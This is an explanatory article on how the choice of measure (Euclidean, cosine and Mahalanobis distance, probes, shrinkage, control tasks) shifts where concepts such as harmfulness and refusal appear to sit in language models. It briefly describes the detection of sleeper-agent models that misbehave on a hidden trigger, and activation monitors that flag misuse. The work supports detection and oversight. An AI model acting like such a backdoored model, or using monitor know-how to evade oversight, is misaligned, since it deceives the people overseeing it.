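# How the Choice of Measure Changes Where Concepts Appear to Sit in Neural Networks

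## What it means to say that a concept sits somewhere in a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots. Researchers in this field often make localization claims, which say that a concept such as harmfulness, honesty or refusal sits at a particular place in a model. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, for example, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) claim that chat models encode whether a request is harmful at the last token of the user's instruction, and whether to refuse it at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later.

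To support this, the researchers sorted instructions into four groups, by whether the instruction was harmful and whether the model refused it. They first located the clusters formed by the model's internal vectors for the two groups it handled as its developers want, refused harmful instructions and accepted harmless ones. Then they checked which cluster each instruction in the other two groups lay closer to. Accepted harmful instructions lay closer to the refused harmful cluster at the last token of the instruction, but closer to the accepted harmless cluster at the end of the prompt.

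So far this is a finding about distances between vectors. The same work includes a detector for harmful requests and an experiment in which adding a vector changes the model's answers. These different kinds of evidence need not indicate the same location in the network.

### From text to hidden states

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, first splits its input into tokens. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is typically thousands long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at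 the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token from those scores.

The vector for one token after a given layer is a hidden state, also known as an activation. Layers do not overwrite it. They add to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field:

hidden state after this layer = hidden state after the previous layer + attention output + MLP output

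The hidden state after layer 20 is therefore the original token vector plus everything twenty layers of attention and MLPs have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, credits the idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

Because each layer adds its output to the stream, it is harder to say where a concept sits. Information that layer 8 writes into the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so finding it at layer 20 does not show that layer 20 computed it.

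Attention also lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, so a hidden state in the middle of a request cannot reflect how the request ends. The two positions that Zhao and colleagues compare come at or after the end of the instruction, so the whole instruction is available at both. Only the fixed tokens that the chat format adds after the user's text lie between them. The team picked these positions because models refused far fewer harmful requests when those fixed tokens were missing. In a LessWrong post with the same title, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, they add that they also looked at neighbouring positions and found the harmfulness pattern only at the last instruction token.

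### What counts as a place

A concept's place in a network can be a layer and a token position, which together identify one hidden state. It can also be a direction in the space of hidden states, along which texts with the concept score higher than texts without it. Two concepts can therefore share a layer and a position but still be separate. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of only about 0.1 between their harmfulness and refusal directions, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. A place can also be a component, such as an attention head (one of several attention units working in parallel in a layer), an MLP or a neuron.

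Layers, heads and neurons may not be the right units for locating a concept. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally divide into these units. Single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to span multiple layers. If so, the claim that "deception sits at layer 14" may be wrong whatever measure is used, because no single layer holds the concept. Directions have a related problem. Barez and colleagues point out that finding one direction that controls refusal does not show that it is the only one, or that it captures everything the model represents about refusal.

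### Reading hidden states

Most localization claims start from a contrast set, which is two groups of texts that should differ only in the concept studied, such as harmful and harmless requests. The researcher runs every text through the model and saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, which gives one cloud of points for each group.

The simplest way to compare two clouds is to average each one and subtract one average from the other. The resulting vector is called the mean difference. Its length is the distance between the averages, and its direction is a candidate for "the harmfulness direction". Zhao and colleagues computed their harmfulness direction this way, from hidden states at the last instruction token.

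A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products, and labels the text harmful if the total passes a threshold. The researcher trains it on some texts and tests it on others. If it labels the test texts accurately, the concept is decodable at that place.

Accuracy, the share of correct labels, depends on where the threshold is set, but AUROC does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Once every harmful text scores higher than every harmless one, AUROC stays at 1 even if the gap between their scores widens.

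Such scores can be high even with very little training data. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. The experimenters computed a direction from the mean difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. Projections onto that direction identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, although the texts used to compute it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

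A high score can also reveal very little about where a concept sits. The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* follows the open model OLMo through its training and finds AUROC values of about 0.9 or more at the earliest checkpoints, including some near random initialization, when the model has learned almost nothing. According to the post, this is probably because a few telltale words are enough to separate the two groups in the contrast set. Such a contrast set locates vocabulary rather than harmfulness, and a better classifier would not fix that.

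To locate a concept, researchers compute one measure at every layer and plot the results as a curve, called a layer profile. They take the peak, or the point where the curve turns sharply, as the location. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) gives a typical example. At each layer, it uses the last token's hidden state to compute the average cosine similarity for pairs of normal queries and for pairs of one normal and one malicious query. The two curves are close together in the lower layers and separate in the higher ones, and the paper treats the widening gap as direct evidence of functioning "safety layers".

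The measure doesn't support that reading. The curves show where the angle between normal and malicious queries widens, and they would look the same even if nothing later in the model used the difference.

### Changing hidden states

To find out whether the model makes use of a difference, researchers change the hidden state and watch the output.

Activation patching does this by copying a hidden state from one run of the network into another. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs the second prompt with the hidden state at one layer and position replaced by the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the saved hidden state carried enough information to produce the change. If the answer doesn't change, the relevant information was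 elsewhere. Repeating the swap at every layer also gives a layer profile, which shows effects on the output.

What a transplant tests depends on its direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that restoring a good hidden state in a spoiled run tests whether that state is sufficient for the behaviour, while putting a spoiled hidden state into a good run tests whether the good state is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If a model needs two components jointly, spoiling either one ruins the answer, but restoring only one does not recover it.

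The choice of prompts matters just as much, because a patching experiment, like a contrast set, locates whatever differs between its two inputs. Patching into the Colosseum prompt from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt shows where it handles the language.

Ablation removes a component's output or a direction instead of replacing it with its counterpart from another prompt. To ablate a component, the researcher sets its output to zero or to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer the average, since zero has no special meaning inside the network. To ablate a direction, the researcher subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along it.

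In steering, a researcher multiplies a direction, often the mean difference, by a chosen strength and adds it to the hidden state. Zhao and colleagues found that steering harmless instructions along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse them. Because this result doesn't distinguish the two directions, they appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to each instruction and asked for "Certainly" or "No". For harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

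For all of these procedures, the result is a causal effect:

causal effect = output with the intervention − output without it

If ablating a direction lowers the probability of refusal from 0.9 to 0.2, the effect is −0.7 when the value before ablation is subtracted from the value after. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) uses this order. Barez and colleagues use the opposite order and would report +0.7 for the same ablation, so anyone comparing papers has to check which order each one uses.

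"Output" also needs a definition, because the same term can refer to different measures. Zhao and colleagues' refusal rate counts replies with phrases such as "Sorry" in their first steering experiment, but counts the answer "No" in the experiment with the appended question. A reader of their LessWrong post objected that answering "No" to a question is hardly declining to answer it. The team accepted that the refusal direction may work at a shallower level, by directly eliciting words of refusal.

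### Three questions behind one word

Saying that harmfulness "sits" at some location in a network can mean that the representations of harmful and harmless inputs are far apart there, that the concept can be read from the representations there, or that the model uses the concept there.

The table assigns the common measures to these questions, including two measures not yet introduced. Mahalanobis distance rescales each direction by how much texts of the same class vary along it, so it is closely related to the second question. CKA (centered kernel alignment) measures how alike two sets of pairwise similarities are, so it provides information about the classes only if one set groups the texts by class.

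| Question | Measures | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Are the classes far apart here? | Euclidean, cosine and Mahalanobis distance; CKA against a grouping by class | Whether the model uses the gap |
| Can the concept be read here? | Probe accuracy, AUROC | Whether the model uses what the probe reads |
| Does the model use it here? | Effect of patching, ablation or steering | Whether other places matter as well |

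The distance between two class averages does not determine how easily the classes can be told apart, because that also depends on how widely the individual texts scatter around each average. The classes may overlap even when their averages are far apart, and a tiny gap can be enough to separate them if the texts hardly scatter.

The features a probe reads can differ from those the model uses most. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into many simpler features, and ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to it. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, so the probe did pick up some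 features that mattered to the answer, but most of the features it weighted heavily were not among those that mattered most. Removing features from both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, while removing an equal number from the probe's list alone flipped 6% and removing random features flipped 1%.

Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from a probe's low accuracy that a model does not encode a concept, because the concept may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect.

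The compute required probably has a large influence on which question researchers answer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) observes that a probe sweep over all layers takes little compute, while an intervention sweep takes a lot. This makes it tempting to run a probe sweep and report the results as if they came from interventions.

By these standards, the claim about harmfulness and refusal is better supported than many. The clusters answer the first question, and the detector answers the second. The steering experiments only partly answer the third, because they show what the model does when someone alters its hidden states. This is weaker than showing that the model relies on the last instruction token without such intervention.

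### Why safety work needs the answer

Sharkey and colleagues write that the field's goals include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and modifying their internal mechanisms. Both require choosing where in the network to look or intervene.

An activation monitor, as *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses the term, is a lightweight classifier that reads a model's activations while the model generates text. It can score every token and flag harm in the middle of an answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces such monitors back to probes that researchers first used for diagnosis. Anyone who installs a monitor has to decide where in the model to attach it, and *Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running probes on live models, provides a format for specifying the extraction points and token positions.

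The second question is the one that matters for this purpose, because a monitor can use information that the model itself ignores, as long as that information is still readable in the texts that real users send. The detector that Zhao and colleagues built on their harmfulness clusters correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that use persuasion on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model built specifically for such filtering.

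A developer who wants to strengthen or suppress a behaviour needs a place where changing the hidden state alters the output. A direction from which the concept can be read is not enough if the model does not use it. According to Barez and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues (2024) chose where to intervene on refusal by searching across layers and across the token positions after the instruction for the mean difference that steered refusal best.

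Fine-tuning a model on new data can weaken its refusals even when the data look harmless. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* identifies a small block of adjacent middle layers as crucial for telling malicious queries from normal ones and freezes them during fine-tuning. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* also looks for safety-sensitive layers, but uses their hidden states to find the training examples that would weaken refusals. Filtering requires layers where harmful examples are readable, whereas freezing requires the layers that refusal depends on. A developer who uses a distance curve to choose which layers to freeze may therefore protect the wrong ones and let fine-tuning weaken the model's refusals.

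## What distances and probes compute, and why they rank layers differently

Distance curves and probe scores start from the same two sets of hidden states but measure the gap between them differently. Euclidean distance measures the gap without rescaling it, cosine distance depends on where the origin lies, and the remaining measures divide the gap by the spread of the texts' hidden states in different ways. Two researchers with identical activations can therefore locate the same concept at different layers.

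### The formulas

At a given layer, μ₀ and μ₁ are the average hidden states of the harmless and harmful texts, and δ = μ₁ − μ₀ is the mean difference. The within-class covariance Σ is a matrix with one row and one column per dimension of the hidden state. Its diagonal holds the variance of each dimension among texts of the same class, and the other entries show how pairs of dimensions vary together. If the two classes have different covariances, researchers usually average them.

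Euclidean distance is the length of the mean difference:

Euclidean distance = ‖δ‖

Cosine distance depends on the angle between the two averages, measured from the origin. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite:

cosine distance = 1 − (μ₀ · μ₁) / (‖μ₀‖ ‖μ₁‖)

Distance over total spread divides the gap by a single number for the scatter of the texts. The trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the variances of all dimensions:

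distance over total spread = ‖δ‖ / √(tr Σ)

*The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) computes this quantity at every layer of 35 models to find where seven concepts, including credibility and negation, become separable.

Mahalanobis distance uses the whole covariance matrix:

D = √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

When the dimensions vary independently, this simplifies to D² = δ₁²/σ₁² + δ₂²/σ₂² + …, where σ₁² is the variance of the first dimension. Each part of the gap is then measured in standard deviations of its dimension. When the dimensions vary together, the formula does the same along rotated axes.

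The Fisher discriminant is a direction rather than a distance:

w = Σ⁻¹ δ

The direction w is the difference between the class means, tilted away from directions in which texts of the same class vary widely. When w is used as a linear probe, the score for each hidden state h is w · h.

### Rescaling, rotation and the origin

The numbers in a hidden state have no natural unit or zero point, so it matters which measures change when someone changes the coordinates.

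| Measure | Multiply all hidden states by c > 0 | Rotate the axes | Shift the origin | Stretch one axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | c times as large | same | same | changes |
| Cosine distance | same | same | changes | changes |
| Distance over total spread | same | same | same | changes |
| Mahalanobis distance | same | same | same | same |
| Ranking of texts by the Fisher discriminant | same | same | same | same |

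Of these measures, only cosine distance depends on the origin. Suppose two classes have averages at (20, 0) and (26, 0). Both averages lie in the same direction from the origin, so their cosine distance is 0. If we move the origin to the midpoint between them, they lie at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and their cosine distance is 2, the largest possible value. The same happens with any two distinct averages. Subtracting the overall mean of two equally large classes therefore gives a cosine distance of 2 at every layer, which doesn't show where the classes separate.

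The last column shows why Mahalanobis distance is preferable for questions about what a probe can read. A probe can compensate for a stretched axis by shrinking the matching weight, so stretching doesn't change the information it can read. Only a measure that is also unaffected by stretching can track that information reliably.

### From Mahalanobis distance to accuracy

Under simple assumptions Mahalanobis distance fixes how well any probe can do. Suppose the two classes are equally large and each follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve in many dimensions, with the same covariance Σ. Along any probe direction w, the scores of each class then form an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation √(wᵀΣw), and the centres of the two curves lie w · δ apart. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, call the ratio of these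 two quantities the probe's signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR(w) = (w · δ) / √(wᵀ Σ w)

The best threshold is halfway between the two centres, SNR/2 standard deviations from each. The probe mislabels a text whose score falls on the wrong side of this threshold, so its accuracy is Φ(SNR/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The difference between their scores has mean w · δ and variance 2wᵀΣw, because the variances of two independent scores add up. AUROC is therefore Φ(SNR/√2).

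Both results rise with the signal-to-noise ratio, so the best probe is the one that maximizes it. To find it, change the coordinates so that each class becomes a round cloud with variance 1 in every direction. In these coordinates the signal-to-noise ratio is the component of the mean difference along the probe, which is largest when the probe points straight along the mean difference. The maximum is the length of the mean difference in the new coordinates, and that length is D. Back in the original coordinates, the winning probe is the Fisher discriminant. Hence:

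best accuracy = Φ(D/2)

best AUROC = Φ(D/√2)

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that when both classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the Fisher discriminant is the direction of the optimal classifier. A curved boundary would therefore do no better in that case.

The bell-curve assumption seems tolerable for real hidden states, because it has to hold only for the scores along a probe. Ying and colleagues measured the skewness of such scores across several models and datasets and found it within ±0.5 in 73% of cases (a bell curve has a skewness of 0). The assumption of equal covariance is harder to defend. If the covariances differ, the AUROC of a given direction still follows from the average covariance, but the accuracy formula is no longer exact, and a curved boundary can classify more accurately than any linear probe.

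The derivation also shows how much accuracy a probe can lose by using a poor direction. Suppose the mean difference is (6, 1) and the variances are 36 and 0.04. Most of the gap lies along the first dimension, where the texts scatter widely. A probe along the mean difference has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.03 and an accuracy of 70%. The Fisher discriminant, which points almost entirely along the second dimension, has a ratio of 5.1 and labels more than 99% of texts correctly. A researcher who used only the first probe would conclude that this layer hardly encodes the concept.

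### Three layers, three different winners

We can compare the distances at three layers of a hypothetical model with two-dimensional hidden states. At each layer, the two classes are Gaussian and the dimensions vary independently.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (20, 0) and (26, 0) | (20, 0) and (20, 1) |
| Variances within each class | 1 and 1 | 36 and 1 | 36 and 0.04 |
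| Euclidean distance | 1.41 | 6 | 1 |
| Cosine distance | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Distance over total spread | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.41 | 1 | 5 |
| Best accuracy | 76% | 69% | 99% |
| Best AUROC | 0.84 | 0.76 | above 0.999 |

Layer 2 ranks first by Euclidean distance, layer 1 by cosine distance and layer 3 by Mahalanobis distance. Layer 2 has by far the widest gap between the classes, but its texts vary along the same direction with a standard deviation of 6, so the classes overlap heavily. At layer 3 the gap is only 1, but the texts hardly vary along that dimension.

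Dividing distance by total spread is meant to correct for scatter, but it ranks layer 3, the most separable layer, last. Nearly all of that layer's scatter lies along the first dimension, where it does not mix the classes, but the trace still includes it. (CKA against the class labels would also rank layer 3 last.) Henry acknowledges that the quantity is not Fisher's criterion and that two layers with equal values can differ in how separable they are, because a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the trace.

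The distance over total spread can also be small when the two groups are easy to tell apart. In a cloud that scatters equally in all d dimensions, D equals √d times this ratio. The hidden states of GPT-2-XL have 1,600 dimensions, so a ratio of only 0.1 could correspond to D = 4 and an accuracy of 98%. Henry interprets a low value to mean that the two groups are "still jumbled together", but this need not be true.

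Such reversals occur in real models. In *EMOTION2SKILL*, Lin, Geng and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer of Qwen3-8B that best distinguishes 27 emotions. They assigned each text the emotion whose direction had the highest cosine similarity to the text's hidden state, and also computed the ratio of between-class to within-class variance. Both measures peaked at layer 24, where accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 8.2% for random guessing. But they ranked layers 20 and 22 in opposite orders. Layer 20 had the higher variance ratio (1.52 against 1.21) but the lower accuracy (21.7% against 30.5%). They chose their layer by accuracy and kept the ratio as a diagnostic.

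### Why the same clouds leave the causal effect open

For a small change v to a hidden state, the change in the output is approximately

effect = g · v

where g is the sensitivity, a vector that records how strongly the output responds to each dimension. The sensitivity depends on the weights of the later layers. It appears in none of the formulas above, and nobody can compute it from the two clouds.

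In the earlier example, the effect of shifting a hidden state from the harmless average to the harmful one at layer 2 or 3 depends on how the later layers respond. If their sensitivity is (0.5, 0), the shift changes the output by 3 at layer 2, where the mean difference is (6, 0). It has no effect at layer 3, where the mean difference is (0, 1), although a probe there is right 99% of the time. If the sensitivity is instead (0, 3), the shift has no effect at layer 2 and changes the output by 3 at layer 3. The hidden states are the same in both cases, so every distance and probe score is too.

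The same formula helps in judging experiments that look like interventions. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, added mean differences to hidden states to turn, for example, a past tense into an "-ing" form, and reported that inflection is highly steerable in most of the models they tried. They judged success by whether their own trained probe changed its prediction. With a Fisher discriminant as the probe, adding the mean difference always raises the score, by w · δ = D², whatever the later layers do. A flipped probe is therefore further evidence about the two clouds, and the effect on the model's words remains unmeasured. (Even with the output as the yardstick, the direction that reads a concept best need not be the one that steers it best.)

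### Growing norms and dominant dimensions

The first two dimensions of a toy model can represent a difficulty found in real transformers, where the norms of hidden states grow with depth and a few dimensions have far larger magnitudes than the rest.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the norm of the residual stream, the length of the hidden-state vector, tends to grow when layers add vectors that point partly in the same direction as the existing one. *LayerRoPE* (2026) calls this growth well known in pre-norm transformers, a common design in which each block normalizes its input first. If all hidden states double in length between two layers, the Euclidean distance between the classes also doubles, but the texts are no easier to classify. Euclidean distance therefore tends to rank late layers higher.

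Normalization also means that length has little effect on what the model computes. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that a block's computation depends far more on the direction of the incoming hidden state than on its scale. Comparisons across models are even less reliable, because typical norms differ so much. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, the typical norm was about 10 in a Llama model, 40 in a Qwen model and 40,000 in a Gemma model.

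The choice of whether to correct for length can move a reported location by a long way. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, ran 51 descriptions of depressive symptoms through Gemma-3-27B. Psychiatrists had sorted the descriptions into three groups: mood, bodily symptoms and suicidality. At each of 63 points in the network the team computed the distances between all pairs of descriptions and a statistic, pseudo-F, that compares variation between groups with variation within them. They considered only points where the groups scattered about equally. These were the peaks for the measures based on averaged token vectors:

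| Distance | Hidden states as they are | Hidden states rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | layer 21 (pseudo-F 6.91) | layer 35 (3.66) |
| Cosine | layer 36 (6.35) | layer 40 (6.37) |

Zhu and colleagues chose layer 21. Two other distances that compare whole sets of token vectors also peaked there without rescaling, and the data passed the test for equal scatter by a wider margin than at the later peaks. The agreement between the distances gives only limited support for layer 21, because all three keep the raw vector lengths, and the peaks of the two other distances moved to layer 35 when the hidden states were rescaled to length 1. On new text, the vectors from layer 21 separated depressive passages from descriptions of happy moments with an AUROC of 0.789. But the team tested new text only at layer 21, so the results cannot show that layer 35 or 40 would have done worse.

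Pseudo-F is a ratio, so doubling every hidden state at a layer would leave it unchanged. Rescaling here removed the differences in length between tokens of the same layer. Their influence is subtler than that of growth with depth, and a researcher who has already divided by the spread may well overlook it.

Massive activations cause a different problem. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, describe these as a small number of dimensions with exceptionally large magnitudes. Li and Subramani found values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the maximum in Llama-3-8B stayed around 30 to 40. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that once such an activation emerges, the hidden state carrying it keeps nearly the same direction and size across inputs and later layers.

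A large constant shared by all the activations shrinks the cosine distance between them. At layer 3 of the example, the shared value of 20 in the first dimension reduces the cosine distance to 0.001. If that value were 8,000, the distance would be less than a hundred-millionth, and the best accuracy would still be 99%. The constant doesn't affect the Euclidean distance between class means, because it cancels in the subtraction. The large dimension distorts that distance only if its value varies. A 1% shift in a value of 8,000 is 80, enough to swamp differences of ordinary size in other dimensions.

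Massive activations often sit at the first token of a text, so Zhu and colleagues discarded that token before averaging. Another remedy is to remove the directions along which hidden states vary most. Godoy Ortiz (2026) tested this in *Meaning Contracts* with 1,200 sentences in five languages, expressing 40 simple properties such as "hot" in different wordings. The test was whether sentences about the same property were closest together, those about related properties farther apart, and those about unrelated properties farthest apart. Under cosine similarity of the raw hidden states, averaged over tokens, this order held at no layer of three models and at two layers of a fourth, because similarity depended mainly on which languages the sentences were in. Removing five to eight directions raised this to between 19% and 76% of layers, depending on the model. It also made the matching sentence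 in another language easier to find. At the middle of Llama 3.2 3B, the nearest neighbour was correct 61% of the time, up from 23%.

This remedy requires choosing how many directions to remove. In Godoy Ortiz's sweep, removing one to three directions gave no layer of any model the expected order. Gemma 4 had that order in 12 layers after four removals, in 6 layers after six, and in 17 layers after ten. So a claim that semantic order emerges at a certain layer of Gemma depends on how many directions were removed, and no number is obviously correct.

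### A covariance matrix without an inverse

In theory, Mahalanobis distance avoids these problems by dividing large and noisy dimensions by their own spread. But this requires estimating Σ and inverting it, and a hidden state typically has several thousand dimensions, while a contrast set may have a few hundred texts. With n texts in two classes, the deviations from the class averages span at most n − 2 directions. In every direction perpendicular to these, the estimated variance is exactly zero, so the formula divides by zero.

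In this situation, according to Sadeghi and Becker, the probe approaches the part of the mean difference orthogonal to all the within-class deviations, which is not the Fisher discriminant, as the correction that makes Σ invertible goes to zero. All training texts in a class get the same score along that direction, so the training data look perfectly separated, but this doesn't show whether the probe will separate new texts.

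The standard remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with that of a round cloud:

Σ(α) = (1 − α) Σ + α τ I

Here τ is the average variance per dimension, I is the identity matrix and α lies between 0 and 1. Sadeghi and Becker add a multiple of I instead, which gives the same directions. Their best probes for telling true from false answers had AUROCs of 0.960 to 0.968 in three models, with added amounts between 0.3τ and 3τ. Expressing the amount in units of τ matters because the average variance was about 0.01 in the Llama model and several thousand in the Gemma model. The same raw number would have erased the covariance structure in Llama and left it almost uncorrected in Gemma.

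Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage chooses α from the data. Ying and colleagues compared it with the full covariance and with a diagonal version that keeps only the variance of each dimension. They used each to compute Mahalanobis cosine similarity, a measure of the angle between two probes, and to predict from it how well a probe transfers to new data. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and the full covariance predicted transfer equally well. With the diagonal version, the share of variation explained on a group of general language benchmarks fell from 94% to 0.2%. Rescaling each dimension separately therefore can't replace the other two methods, because much of the scatter in real hidden states involves many dimensions moving together.

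Shrinkage, however, can change how the layers rank. At α = 1 only the round cloud is left, and the Mahalanobis distance becomes √d times the distance over total spread, the measure that put layer 3 last. At α = 0.5, the distances in the three-layer example are 1.41, 1.15 and 0.33, so layer 3 is already last. It loses first place as soon as α exceeds about 0.026, because even a small share of the large variance along the first dimension is far larger than the tiny variance along the second.

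Shrinkage affects the probe's direction less than it affects the distance. At layer 3, the shrunken Fisher discriminant still points along the second dimension for every α below 1, and it still labels 99% of texts correctly. It is therefore safer to use shrinkage to find a direction and then measure that direction's accuracy on texts not used to estimate it. Comparing layers by their shrunken distances risks the error that Mahalanobis distance was supposed to prevent.

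Godoy Ortiz keeps only the 128 or 256 directions in which the sentences vary most, because he considers estimates for the others unstable. At layer 3, keeping only the leading direction would reduce the distance between the classes to 0. The number of directions also affected his results when he tested for a second ordering, in which exact translations are closest and free rewordings of the same idea are farthest apart. At the last token, 42% to 70% of layers in three of the models had this ordering with 256 directions, and more than 90% did with 512.

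That second order is odd at first sight, because it places two rewordings of one idea farther apart than two sentences on unrelated topics. The explanation lies in the covariance. Godoy Ortiz used the covariance of all sentences together, which includes the differences between concepts, so dividing by it shrinks exactly those differences. For two equally large classes the effect is easy to calculate. The total covariance is Σ + ¼δδᵀ, and the distance it gives is

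D / √(1 + D²/4)

This never exceeds 2. The three layers of the example would score 1.15, 0.89 and 1.86, so their ranking stays the same, but the lead of layer 3 looks modest. With many concepts at once, even the ranking of pairs can change. Two papers that both report "Mahalanobis distance" may therefore be reporting quite different quantities.

### Probes that separate anything

The same shortage of data also affects trained probes. A linear probe has one adjustable weight per dimension and must satisfy one condition per text to fit its training labels. With 1,000 texts and 4,096 weights, the probe can fit any labels, even random ones, unless some hidden states are exact linear combinations of others. Perfect accuracy on the training texts is therefore guaranteed at nearly every layer.

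On the halves of their datasets used for training, Ying and colleagues measured distances D from 22 to 2,725. Taken at face value, even the smallest would mean fewer than one mistake in 10²⁷ texts. The distances are probably inflated in part by the number of dimensions, since a hidden state of Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers and one dataset has only 371 texts. For this reason, the team computed its AUROC values on the other halves.

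Testing on separate texts removes the guarantee, but accuracy still cannot exceed 100%. Between D = 5 and D = 10, the best accuracy rises from 99.4% to almost 100%, a difference of six errors on 1,000 test texts. When scores are this close to the maximum, they differ little between layers, and chance may determine which layer scores highest. In a sweep over ten depths, Sadeghi and Becker found that the layer they had picked in advance had an average AUROC within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model. The preselected layer therefore works nearly as well for a probe, but such a small lead is weak evidence that the concept sits in the best layer.

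Testing a probe on separate texts also does not rule out one kind of memorization. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from its hidden state. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe can do well by memorizing each word's usual label, even if the model does not represent parts of speech.

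Their answer was the control task. They gave every distinct word a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and trained a second probe to predict these labels. Because the labels have no linguistic meaning, success on the control task shows how much the probe can memorize from the words alone. They then defined:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In ELMo, an older language model, probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second, but the second-layer probes were substantially more selective. Hewitt and Liang concluded that it was an open question which layer represents parts of speech better.

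Li and Subramani applied control tasks to 25 models. Probes for a word's lexeme, the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share, were 80% to 100% accurate in early layers of the English models and got worse with depth. Their selectivity was close to zero throughout. Probes for inflection, such as tense or plural, stayed at roughly 90% to 100% accuracy at nearly all depths in English, with a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6. Li and Subramani interpret the low selectivity of the lexeme probes as a sign that most of their accuracy comes from surface correlations, although accuracy alone would place word identity in the early layers.

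That conclusion is not settled, because the control task is a poor baseline for word identity. A probe that can identify a word can also learn its random label, so a layer that encodes word identity will support high accuracy on both tasks and a selectivity near zero. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a more general version of this objection. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, reached 74% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real ones. It had the worst selectivity of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that hidden states cannot encode random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states, instead of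 subtracting a control score. Under this measure, a probe that needs more effort to reach the same accuracy scores worse.

The control needs some changes for contrast sets of whole texts. If each request occurs only once and gets its own random label, a probe can't memorize anything that would help on new requests. The control accuracy is then about 50% at every layer, so subtracting it doesn't change the ranking. A useful control would assign the random labels to something that recurs, such as the topic of a request or a conspicuous word in it. The contrast set behind the OLMo result gave an AUROC of about 0.9 in a nearly untrained model. A similar score on control labels assigned by vocabulary would have exposed the problem.

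## What CKA and other similarity scores can and cannot locate

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), representational similarity analysis (RSA) and Procrustes distance measure how similarly two complete sets of hidden states, for example from two layers or two models, arrange the same texts. Unlike probes and distances between two groups of texts at one layer, they do not separate the texts by concept, so a CKA of 0.9 between layers 10 and 11 does not show how either layer represents harmfulness, even if half of the texts are harmful requests. To study a concept with these measures, a researcher has to replace one of the two sets with the concept's labels or record one set under a contrasting condition.

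### How the scores work

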